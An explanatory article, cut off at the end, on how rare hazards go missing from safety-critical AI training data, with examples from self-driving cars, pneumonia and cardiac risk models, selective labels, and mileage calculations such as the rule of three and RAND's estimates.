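# Sampling bias in safety-critical training data when rare hazards are too costly or dangerous to collect

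## What does it mean for a hazard to be missing from training data?

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between how often situations happen in the world and how often they appear in an AI system's training data. It matters most in safety-critical work such as driving, medicine and aviation, where a mistake can injure or kill someone. AI systems in these fields learn from recorded examples such as video from test cars, hospital scans and radar tracks. A *hazard* is a condition or event that can cause serious harm if the system handles it badly, like a child running out from behind a parked van. Most recordings contain very few hazards because hazards are rare and nobody can stage most of them with real people.

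A model's behaviour depends heavily on its *training distribution*, which is how often each kind of situation appears in the data it learns from.

### Learning from an average

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, people supply examples together with the right answers, such as whether a frame contains a pedestrian or a scan shows a tumour. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains in its glossary that a cost function measures the difference between the model's output and the right answer, and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce that difference. The algorithm repeats this over many batches of examples to reduce the average cost across all of them.

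Suppose a share *p* of the examples contains a certain hazard. Then:

average cost = (1 − *p*) × (average cost on ordinary examples) + *p* × (average cost on hazard examples)

If the proportion of hazards, *p*, is 1 in 100,000 and each miss has a loss of 1, failing on every hazard adds 0.00001 to the average loss. Reducing the loss on ordinary examples from 0.01000 to 0.00999 lowers the average by about the same amount. The average doesn't account for harm to people unless someone adds a term for it.

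The hazard also hardly ever turns up while the model is learning. With batches of 1,000 examples, about 99 batches in 100 contain no instance of it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the useful information about rare events as buried under normal data, and they put the imbalance in safety-critical driving perception at often more than a million to one. Practitioners know the problem too. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 people who work with data for AI, one of whom warned that "edge cases are drowned in the signal of the average". (An edge case is an unusual situation within the range the system should cope with.)

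### Ten clips in a million

Suppose a carmaker collects a million short video clips, and about ten of them, or 1 in 100,000, show a person lying in the road. A model that misses all ten and gets everything else right is 99.999% accurate. Another model that catches all ten but makes twenty trivial mistakes elsewhere is 99.998% accurate. Choosing between them on accuracy would favor the first model, even though a car using it could run over a person lying in the road.

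Testing doesn't reliably reveal this problem, because the test data has the same shortage of hazards as the training data. Developers normally keep part of their data out of training and test the finished model on it. If they hold back a random fifth, the 200,000 test clips contain about two people lying in the road, and there is roughly an 11% chance that they contain none (0.8 to the tenth power). Even with two such clips, a model that fails in half of all such encounters has a one in four chance of getting both right.

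The same thing happens in real data. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, took 1,000 frames from a public collection of driving images and tagged them for conditions that make pedestrians hard to spot. A simple brightness rule tagged two frames (0.2%) as night. A random sample of 200 of the frames contained neither, so any score from that sample measures only daytime performance. A random sample of that size would miss both night frames 64% of the time. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a 2026 survey, finds more broadly that standard driving benchmarks often under-sample the main sources of risk.

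### Rare, under-recorded and absent

A person lying in the road is a *rare* hazard, meaning that the data contain it as often as it occurs, but it seldom occurs. A car driving the wrong way down a motorway is another. A fleet that records every kilometre it drives will capture all its encounters with these hazards and still have only a handful of examples. Malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous inherited reaction to certain anaesthetics, is a rare hazard in medicine. A hospital can record every case and still have almost no examples to train on.

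An *under-recorded* hazard appears in the data less often than it occurs. Hüger's night frames are an example, since far more than a five-hundredth of real driving happens in the dark. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a review of studies that trained clinical AI on American patients. In 71% of the studies, some or all of the patients came from California, Massachusetts or New York. A complication that is more common elsewhere in the country will look rarer in such data than it is.

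An *absent* hazard has no examples in the data. The same review found 34 states that had contributed no patients to any of the studies, so a danger confined to those states, such as a regional infection, would be missing. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed someone who analyses crash data from a vehicle fleet, who explained that the most violent crashes destroy the car's recording hardware. A team can study 10,000 crashes and believe that it understands crashes, while lacking the worst 10%, which by this person's account make up 95% of the fatal accidents. Those percentages are rough, since they come from one practitioner's remark in an interview, but destroyed recorders would leave a gap in the data whatever the exact figures.

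Collecting more data affects the three gaps differently, as the example of the million clips shows. In every row below, the hazard occurs in 1 of every 100,000 clip-length stretches of actual driving.

| Gap | How often the data contain it | Expected in 1 million clips | Expected in 10 million clips | Sampling bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | No |
| Under-recorded (nine in ten go missing) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
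| Absent | Never | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Strictly speaking, only under-recorded and absent hazards involve sampling bias. EASA defines bias in data as a failure to represent the population or phenomenon under study, and an accurate record of a rare hazard does represent it. But if a model has only ten examples of a hazard, the resulting harm is the same whether the hazard is rare or was under-recorded.

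The distinction is still useful because developers can use it to judge whether collecting more data in the same way will help. But they can't make it from the dataset alone. If a hazard appears in one clip in a million, it could be very rare and accurately represented, or more common but mostly missed by the cameras. Telling these apart requires an outside source on how often the hazard occurs, such as police reports or a hospital registry. The classification also depends on the dataset. For example, night was under-recorded in Hüger's 1,000 frames and absent from the random 200.

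### Why everyday frequency can be the wrong target

Making a dataset match the world can be the wrong goal for safety, even if bias is defined as a mismatch between the two, because the harm a hazard does is not proportional to how often it occurs.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a risk-management guide from the US standards agency, defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are. The simplest version multiplies the two. In a made-up example, a parking scrape happens once in 1,000 trips and costs $500, so it adds 50 cents of expected harm per trip. A fatal collision happens once in 10 million trips, and an analyst values the loss at $10 million, so it adds a dollar. The collision carries twice the risk, yet an accurate record of 10 million trips would contain about 10,000 scrapes and one collision.

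Actual crashes are skewed in the same direction. According to *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, crashes that year killed an estimated 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles. That is about 630 damaged vehicles for every death, so a sample that mirrors everyday crashes would consist mostly of vehicle damage. But most of the harm, by NHTSA's accounting, was lost quality of life, which raised the total from $340 billion in economic costs to nearly $1.4 trillion.

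When NHTSA studies crashes, it deliberately samples some types more heavily than others relative to how often they occur. Its *Supporting Statement for the Crash Report Sampling System (Part B)* sets a target share of the sample for each type of crash. The largest group, mostly crashes that damaged property and hurt nobody, makes up 39.0% of all crashes but only 20% of the sample. The rest of the sample goes to crashes that the agency has more reason to study. Statisticians can correct for this mismatch when they estimate national totals because they know the proportions, but they couldn't correct for a mismatch they didn't know about.

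### Coverage as the alternative aim

Both approaches can be called "representative", which has caused a lot of confusion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard draw on the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, who in 1979 distinguished the different meanings of a representative sample. One is a *miniature*, in which every group has the same share of the sample as it has of the population. Another is *coverage*, in which the sample contains at least one member of every relevant group, in whatever proportions. For safety, coverage means that the data include each situation the system must handle safely, however rare. These situations come from the system's *operating domain*, meaning the places, weather, speeds, patients or uses for which it is approved. *SCOUT* (2025), a framework for checking driving data, defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes the conditions, behaviours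 and hazards of that domain.

Building a sample for coverage can make predictions less accurate on average. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured this effect on Californian census records by training simple models to predict income. A miniature sample of 31,306 people gave an average squared error of 0.792, practically the same as the full training set, which was five times larger. A coverage sample of the same size, built by favouring people with few close neighbours in the data, gave 0.832, about 5% worse. But it reduced the measured disparity between predictions for White workers and Native American workers, who made up 0.9% of the records, from 0.240 to 0.164. A second way of building the coverage sample lost less accuracy but also reduced the disparity less. The results show that the aims of miniature and coverage samples conflict in practice, even with the same amount of data. They measure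 unequal predictions rather than missed dangers, so they can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a carmaker would lose on the road by choosing coverage.

Aviation regulators want both, under different names. As Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain, EASA asks developers to show that their data are *representative* (they follow the distribution set out for the operating domain) and *complete* (they span the whole domain), without fixing a numerical threshold for either. To check representativeness, Stefani and colleagues sort each condition's values into bins and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

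*D* = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*)

Here *P* is the share each bin should have and *Q* is the share it has in the data. A perfect match gives zero, and on the suggested scale a value below 0.05 is excellent. An empty bin gets a token share of one in a million to keep the sum finite.

If the person lying in the road has its own bin with a target share of 1 in 100,000, and that bin is empty while everything else matches exactly, the divergence is roughly 0.00001, thousands of times below the cut-off for "excellent". A dataset can therefore be rated excellent on a frequency check while containing no instance of the hazard. In Stefani and colleagues' method, a separate completeness check, which looks for missing combinations of conditions, has to catch the omission.

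The size of a dataset is most misleading when a hazard is a combination of conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a hospital robot on a wet floor, at night, in a crowded corridor, with a wheelchair user present. A hundred thousand runs through empty corridors in daylight do not cover this case. If each of the four conditions occurred independently in a tenth of runs, all four would coincide in 1 run in 10,000, and there are many other such combinations. Engineers use the term *long tail* for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together occur regularly. A thousand different hazards that each appear in 1 in 100,000 clips would together appear in about 1 in 100. The paper recommends setting a minimum number of examples for every safety-critical combination before seeing any results.

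Selecting frames from existing data can make a test set more revealing, but it can't supply hazards that nobody recorded. Hüger scored each frame by the conditions it contained, giving more weight to those that were severe, plausible in city traffic, hard to detect, or likely to invite too much trust in the system. Of the 200 highest-scoring frames, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of a random sample. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. A frame could count only if it carried a risk tag, and 634 of the 1,000 frames carried none, so a typical random sample could not have scored much above 37%. For night driving, the ranking could find only the two frames that existed.

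Coverage also depends on listing the right situations, because a dataset can include every listed situation and still miss a hazard that isn't on the list. Hüger wanted to include pedestrians at crosswalks but dropped the category because the tagging signals couldn't identify it reliably. Situations that nobody thinks to list are a worse problem. EASA uses the term *novelty* for data that appear to belong inside the operating domain only because its description lacks a parameter that would have set them apart.

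## Why do rare hazards go missing when data are collected?

A team can list a hazard and still end up with no examples of it. Sometimes the hazard is just uncommon. In other cases, the way people drive, treat patients, record events or clean the data keeps it out of the dataset. Collecting more data of the same kind usually wouldn't help, but that depends on the cause.

### The event seldom happens

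*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a US road death rate of 1.26 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023, or about one death every 79 million miles, so sensor recordings of serious crashes are scarce. SHRP2, an American study that fitted instruments to volunteers' cars, captured only 1,000 to 2,000 crashes over millions of miles. Most were minor, and many recordings lacked some sensor data.

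The few crashes that are recorded also differ from one another. When an obstacle suddenly appears, some drivers brake hard, others swerve and others freeze. Ten recordings of a sudden obstacle might therefore contain only three or four examples of each reaction, on different roads and in different weather.

Collecting more data of the same kind does work here, but slowly. Li and colleagues point out that people keep getting hurt during the years it takes to record enough crashes for a stable estimate. They want models to learn from *near misses* too, which are dangerous encounters that ended without harm, because SHRP2 recorded many more of these than crashes.

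### Skilled drivers stay out of trouble

Developers train many driving systems to imitate recordings of expert drivers, but experts seldom make the mistakes that a model needs to learn to correct.

Researchers noticed this early. *ALVINN* (1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn scenes showing the road from many positions and angles. But he was already planning to train it on real camera images while a person drove, and he warned that the network would also need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake.

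To train Pomerleau's driving network, a person drove a van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to match each camera image to the driver's steering. As Pomerleau explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), a person who keeps to the centre of the road never shows the network how to recover from drifting off it. His software therefore shifted each image to create 14 extra views, seven on each side, of what the camera would have seen at 0.25-metre intervals up to 1.75 metres off course, and it changed the correct steering for each view. In another version, described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the software also rotated the images, and the new steering was set to bring the displaced van to the point the driver had been aiming for. The trained network could drive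 at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

Shifting images filled only the gap it was designed to fill. On one dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer largely by the ditch. When it drove the road in the opposite direction, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. More trips in the original direction would not have helped, because the ditch would still have been on the right.

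Almost three decades later, Waymo researchers ran into the same problem with far more data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a model on up to 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that imitation alone was not enough. The model received a simplified overhead map of the road, with other vehicles drawn as boxes, and predicted a path for its own car. The car sometimes got stuck behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street, or hit it. A small steering error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the model is more likely to make another error, and the errors build up.

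The model could also learn the wrong cue from smooth expert driving. An expert approaching a stop sign is already slowing down, so a model given the car's past motion may learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. To prevent this, the researchers hid that motion in half of the training examples.

The researchers' main remedy was to add mistakes to the recordings. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve that led back to the original path. Some altered paths hit other cars or left the road, and the researchers kept these because the real data contained no collisions. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the model wouldn't learn to drive erratically. They also penalized the model for predicting a path that overlapped another object or left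 the road.

In 20 simulated tests that started the car off-centre on the approach to a bend, the model trained by imitation alone never recovered. With the altered paths added to its training, the model recovered in half of the tests, those with lower starting speeds. The two versions that also had the new penalties and put less emphasis on imitation recovered in all 20. The altered paths helped less in avoiding the parked car. A model trained with them but without the penalties still hit it about half the time, while the final version hit it in 10% of tests, some of which left too little time to steer around it.

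Ordinary testing would not have revealed any of this. On 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving, the imitation-only model predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version did, so a team choosing between them on that score would have picked the model that drove much worse.

Recording more expert driving does little to fix the shortage of examples of a car off course, because experts mostly keep the car in the right place. The recordings may accurately show how often people drift off course, but the model drifts more often when it drives, and safety depends on the model's rate. One of the people interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues in 2026 said that developers must judge whether recorded human driving was good behaviour to learn.

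### Treatment hides the danger

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to estimate a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that patients with asthma probably also died less often because they pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

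Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, intensive care cuts this to 8%, and 11% of other patients die. The hospital would record death rates of 8% and 11%, so a model trained on its records would rate asthma patients as lower risk and might recommend sending them home. If the hospital followed that recommendation, their risk of death would rise back towards 20%. Ten times as many records would not correct the error, because they would only make the 8% estimate more precise.

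The researchers could have removed the asthma rule from any of their models, but they worried about other patterns they hadn't noticed. Neural networks were their most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But nobody could see what else the networks had learned, so the project went ahead with logistic regression.

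Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that graphs each factor's effect separately, so that a doctor can inspect and redraw it. They trained and tested the model on records of 14,199 patients, and the asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Redrawing a graph can make the model safer, but the correction comes from the doctor's knowledge, because the data contain very little about asthma patients who went without prompt, intensive treatment.

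Newer data have the same problem. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, studied three datasets that together span decades of intensive care at one hospital. In all three, the risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range, but fell once it passed 150 milliequivalents per litre, the point at which doctors gave more fluids. Some other distortions faded over the years, but the one for creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, grew. In the most recent data, risk dropped sharply for the patients with the worst creatinine readings, who were more likely to receive dialysis. As treatment improves, the records can become more misleading about what happens without it.

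Stopping treatment can also hide whether a patient would have recovered. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have recovered their brain function, because doctors withdrew life support or another fatal problem, such as organ failure, intervened. If developers label all these patients as "did not recover", the model largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment. Doctors who trusted its predictions might then withdraw life support from similar patients, whose deaths would seem to confirm those predictions.

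Shen and colleagues used expert estimates from an earlier project as a partial substitute for the missing outcomes. Three to five experts had reviewed each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Training a model to agree with these estimates generally made it less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known. That doesn't settle which model is better, because the experts' estimates may be wrong and can't be checked against actual outcomes.

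### The event decides whether there is a record

The destroyed crash recorders are the clearest case. A product owner who works on fleet data described them to Gopinath and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations for 45 to 60 minutes each between April and June 2026. The researchers deliberately favoured people in safety-critical AI, so nine of the 16 worked in that field, mostly on cars, and they found some participants through referrals. A study like this can reveal a problem that nobody has measured, but it can't show how common it is.

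If the product owner is right that the lost 10% of crashes include 95% of the fatal ones, the surviving records contain 90% of all crashes but only 5% of the fatal ones. The fatality rate in those records would then be one-eighteenth of the true rate. Recording ten times as many crashes with the same hardware would not change that ratio.

Police reports, by contrast, miss 30–40% of crashes that cause minor injuries or none, according to Li and colleagues. Comparing these reports with recorder data would help a team work out how many fatal crashes its recorders had lost, but the reports can't replace the missing sensor data. To capture that data, the team would need recorders that survive the impact or cars that transmit their data before it.

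Medicine has an equivalent problem, because a diagnosis often exists only if a doctor ordered a test. Researchers call labels recorded this way *selective labels*. The simplest mistake is to count everyone who wasn't tested as healthy. When some groups are less likely than others to get the test, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) calls this problem "disparate censorship." Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a certain disease. If doctors test 90 of the sick people in the first group and 40 in the second, the records will show disease rates of 9% and 4%. A model trained on them would learn that the second group has less than half the risk of the first.

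Leaving out the untested patients doesn't necessarily solve this. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models for detecting acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Some forms of the condition show up clearly on an ECG and others may not show up at all. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, but only in patients they are already worried about.

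If a patient's ECG looks normal, doctors will usually order this test only when something else alarms them, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. So among patients who get the test, those with normal ECGs are unusually likely to have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show. Take patients with the same ECG, and let *π* be the share who have this hidden disease. If doctors test a fraction *a* of those who have it and a fraction *b* of those who don't, then:

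odds of hidden disease among tested patients = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *a*/*b*

odds of hidden disease among untested patients = *π*/(1 − *π*) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

In the simulation that Schubert and colleagues ran with the most selective testing, doctors test 81.5% of patients with hidden disease and 13.5% of those without it when the ECG is most normal. When the ECG is most abnormal, they test 90% of both groups. If 10% of all patients have hidden disease, then after adding the disease that the ECG can show, 43% of tested patients with the most normal ECGs are ill, compared with 42% of those with the most abnormal ones. Among untested patients, the figures are 7% and 42%. A model that perfectly learned the risks of tested patients would therefore rate the most normal ECGs as slightly riskier than the most abnormal ones, and would greatly overestimate the risk for untested patients with the most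 normal ECGs.

More data from tested patients can't fix this. The problem appeared even though the simulation used exact probabilities, which is like having an unlimited number of tested patients.

Schubert and colleagues found something similar in real patients. They trained three ECG models on people who had undergone the catheter test, to predict who would then need a stent or bypass surgery. Among tested patients, the models' AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. Among patients whose doctors had ordered neither this test nor a stress test, it was between 0.381 and 0.478 for predicting major heart problems or death within 30 days. The two ranges aren't fully comparable, because untested patients had no test result and the researchers had to use a different outcome. But an AUC below 0.5 means the models tended to rank the untested patients who came to harm as safer than those who didn't.

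Choosing a better training target improved the model's scores. Models trained only on forms of the disease that are visible on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG unchanged, scored 0.310. To tell whether the model works for people whom doctors would not normally test, developers still need test results from some of them.

### Ethics, law or cost rules it out

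Engineers can crash a car into a dummy, but they can't run over real pedestrians to see how people move in the last second before impact. Similarly, to learn how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients without intensive care, researchers would have to withhold that care from some of them. Caruana and colleagues say that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care to get unbiased data, and Caruana (2017) made the same point about asthma in a later talk.

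Drug trials have usually excluded pregnant women to protect the fetus, so the trials provide little data on how a drug affects them. Enlarging a trial with the same entry rules would add no pregnant patients. Some pregnant women will take the drug once it is on the market, and their medical records can fill part of the gap, but doctors may watch pregnant patients more closely or treat them sooner. Caruana and colleagues gave a hypothetical example in which pregnant women with pneumonia received more aggressive treatment, so a model might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend against admitting them. Using medical records to get around an ethical barrier can therefore reproduce the asthma problem.

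Privacy and copyright law can also remove data that a team already has. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed one person who works on large general-purpose models and accepts only material with a permissive licence or an explicit contract. Another interviewee pointed out that European privacy law lets people demand the deletion of their data. Such a request hardly affects the data on a common situation, but if a dataset has ten clips of people lying in the road and two of those people ask for deletion, it loses a fifth of those examples. The interviewees who worked on cars were less concerned about privacy law than about whether their data were representative.

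Difficulty and time can keep data from being collected, just as a ban can. Pomerleau used computer-drawn roads in 1989 because photographing enough real roads in different conditions was too difficult, and changing the camera angle would have meant starting again. Shen and colleagues warn that collecting expert estimates takes a lot of doctors' time, and they don't expect every hospital to do it.

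Collecting more data in the same way helps only if the hazard also happens by itself. Nobody may stage a fatal crash, but cameras can record one that happens anyway, so collecting for longer can capture it. If the hazard arises only when somebody does something forbidden, waiting won't produce it.

### Cleaning throws it away

Data cleaning can also remove records of rare hazards. Data often contain faulty readings and wrong labels, so teams clean them before training, but a real emergency can look a lot like an error. For example, malignant hyperthermia, a reaction to anaesthetics, can make a patient's temperature rise extremely fast. A filter that deletes implausible jumps in temperature could delete those readings along with the ones from broken thermometers.

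Rules that drop small categories can also remove rare hazards. If a team drops every category with fewer than 50 examples, the collection of a million clips would lose all ten clips of a person lying in the road. A collection of ten million clips would keep them, since it would have about 100. But if the rule drops every category that makes up less than 0.01% of the data, it would remove these clips however large the collection is, because they make up only about 0.001%.

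Using a model to find labelling mistakes can also remove rare hazards from a dataset. An engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues said that their team trains a first model, runs it over all the data, and reworks any sequence with an unusually large error, on the assumption that a person labelled it wrongly. This catches mistakes on a scale that human reviewers couldn't manage. But a model also tends to make large errors on hazards it has hardly seen, so this method will also flag correctly labelled hazards. Reviewers can keep the hazards they recognise, but a team that deleted high-error sequences automatically would lose them. The interview doesn't show that this team lost any hazards.

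Pomerleau's software did almost the reverse. It kept 200 training images at a time, and whenever 15 new ones arrived, it discarded the ten that the network already handled best, mostly images of ordinary straight road. It chose the other five at random, so that images with bad steering from the human driver wouldn't pile up. Difficult images therefore tended to stay, though some of the driver's mistakes also stayed for a while.

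The way a team codes missing values can also hide a hazard. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant it was normal or nobody had measured it. A patient with a dangerously fast but unmeasured pulse would have the same code as a patient with a normal pulse. Collecting more records with the same coding would repeat the problem.

Some filtering is reasonable. Bansal and colleagues removed motorway driving from their data because their model's view extended only 64 metres ahead, too short a distance for motorway speeds. This does no harm as long as nobody uses the model on a motorway.

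One way to catch accidental losses is to count what remains. In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) built structured lists of emergency vehicles and of image conditions such as blur and poor light, then used automatic searches to compare datasets with the lists. To show how the searches would flag what was missing, they prepared three sets of 504 images: one complete, one without tow trucks and one without fog. The counts also showed that the complete set had 103 images with ambulances and other medical vehicles, rather than the 84 planned for each type of vehicle, because some images showed more than one type. Running the same count before and after cleaning would show whether a filter had removed a listed hazard.

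### Which gaps would more data close?

The table separates lost recordings from missing medical tests because they need different repairs.

| Why the hazard is missing | Kind of gap | Would more of the same data help? | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event seldom happens | Rare | Yes, but slowly | Longer collection; learning from near misses |
| Skilled operators avoid it | Under-recorded or absent, compared with what the model will meet | Very little | Altered recordings that show recovery; penalties for collisions |
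| Treatment changes the outcome | Outcomes without treatment are under-recorded or absent | No | Models that experts can inspect and correct; expert estimates |
| The event destroys the recording | Under-recorded or absent | No | Tougher recorders; live transmission; police reports for the true totals |
| Only some patients get the test | Diagnoses are under-recorded or absent among untested patients | No | Testing some of the others; choosing targets that the model's input can reveal |
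| Ethics, law or cost forbids collection | Usually absent | Only if the hazard also happens by itself | Recording natural cases; simulation |
| Cleaning removes it | Under-recorded or absent | Only if the rule is a fixed minimum count | Keeping the raw data; checking what each filter removes |

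## How much ordinary data would it take to capture them?

Ordinary driving will eventually capture a hazard that is merely rare, but for the worst hazards this can take billions of miles. The number of miles depends heavily on whether a developer wants to prove that a car is safe or to gather examples for training it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. Its true death rate, *r* per mile, needn't be zero, because a fairly dangerous fleet could have been lucky. If every mile carries the same small risk, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is:

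(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ʳⁿ

Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The expression equals 0.05 when *rn* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0, so:

95% upper bound on *r* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. If one death occurred during the test, the fleet would need about 470 million miles, and if two occurred, about 630 million.

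### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, published the first well-known calculation of this kind for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they match it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

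A real fleet will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for two harder tests.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the fleet has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
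| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than people at avoiding deaths, the test would take 215 billion miles.

These figures assume that the human death rate is known exactly, but it changes from year to year. The 2023 rate that Li and colleagues report is about 16% higher than the 2013 rate. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that treating the human rate as uncertain would raise the required mileage. They also assumed a car that can drive anywhere, and compared it with all traffic, including motorcycles.

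The last two rows rely on a bell-curve approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism hardly affects the 11 billion figure, because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But for a car that is 80% safer than human drivers, the same formula gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

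### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's taxis, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo's safety analysis, which covers driving through June 2026, includes 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

That is plenty for comparing injuries. Over the same distance in the same areas, human drivers would have been in about 1,020 crashes that hurt someone, while Waymo's cars were in about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures are about 58 and 3. Luck can't plausibly explain either difference. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal government and publishes the data so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

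The same mileage is too low to show whether the cars kill fewer people. It falls just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the national average, and one death would raise it to about 1.7. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to test fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so there should have been very few. The national average is also a poor comparison for these cars because the analysis leaves out freeways.

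Splitting the miles into smaller groups weakens the evidence. In the Atlanta area, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 0.35 per million miles, higher than the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, where the cars drove 67.1 million miles without such a crash, the upper bound is about 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15. Results can also differ by type of crash in ways the total doesn't show. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13 for human drivers, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

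The results apply only to the conditions the cars drove in. None of the cities gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars stay on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The analysis also pools all software versions, so a flaw in the latest update would barely affect the total.

Earlier in its growth, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, although a larger fleet would do it sooner.

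### Gathering examples is a different problem

To prove that a car is safe by driving it, a developer has to count that car's own miles, preferably with its current software. Training examples can come from anyone's driving, including that of ordinary motorists, and don't have to reflect how often the hazard occurs.

Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles on average. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of recording it at least once. Collecting 1,000 examples would take about 10 billion miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would contain about 27 examples on average.

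A large fleet of ordinary cars could cover the distance much faster. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports that the company, which makes driver-assistance systems, receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. If each drove 30 miles a day, together they would cover 10 billion miles in about six weeks. But the cars would have to detect the hazard and save the right footage, and they are least likely to detect a hazard that their software doesn't recognise.

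A thousand is only a round number here. A model might need far fewer examples of a hazard that resembles something familiar, or far more of one that looks different each time.

### How many kinds are still missing?

Ten billion miles would supply 1,000 examples of one hazard, but a car has to cope with a long tail of different ones, including some that nobody has recorded yet. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 after wartime work with Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how much is missing:

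chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (events recorded)

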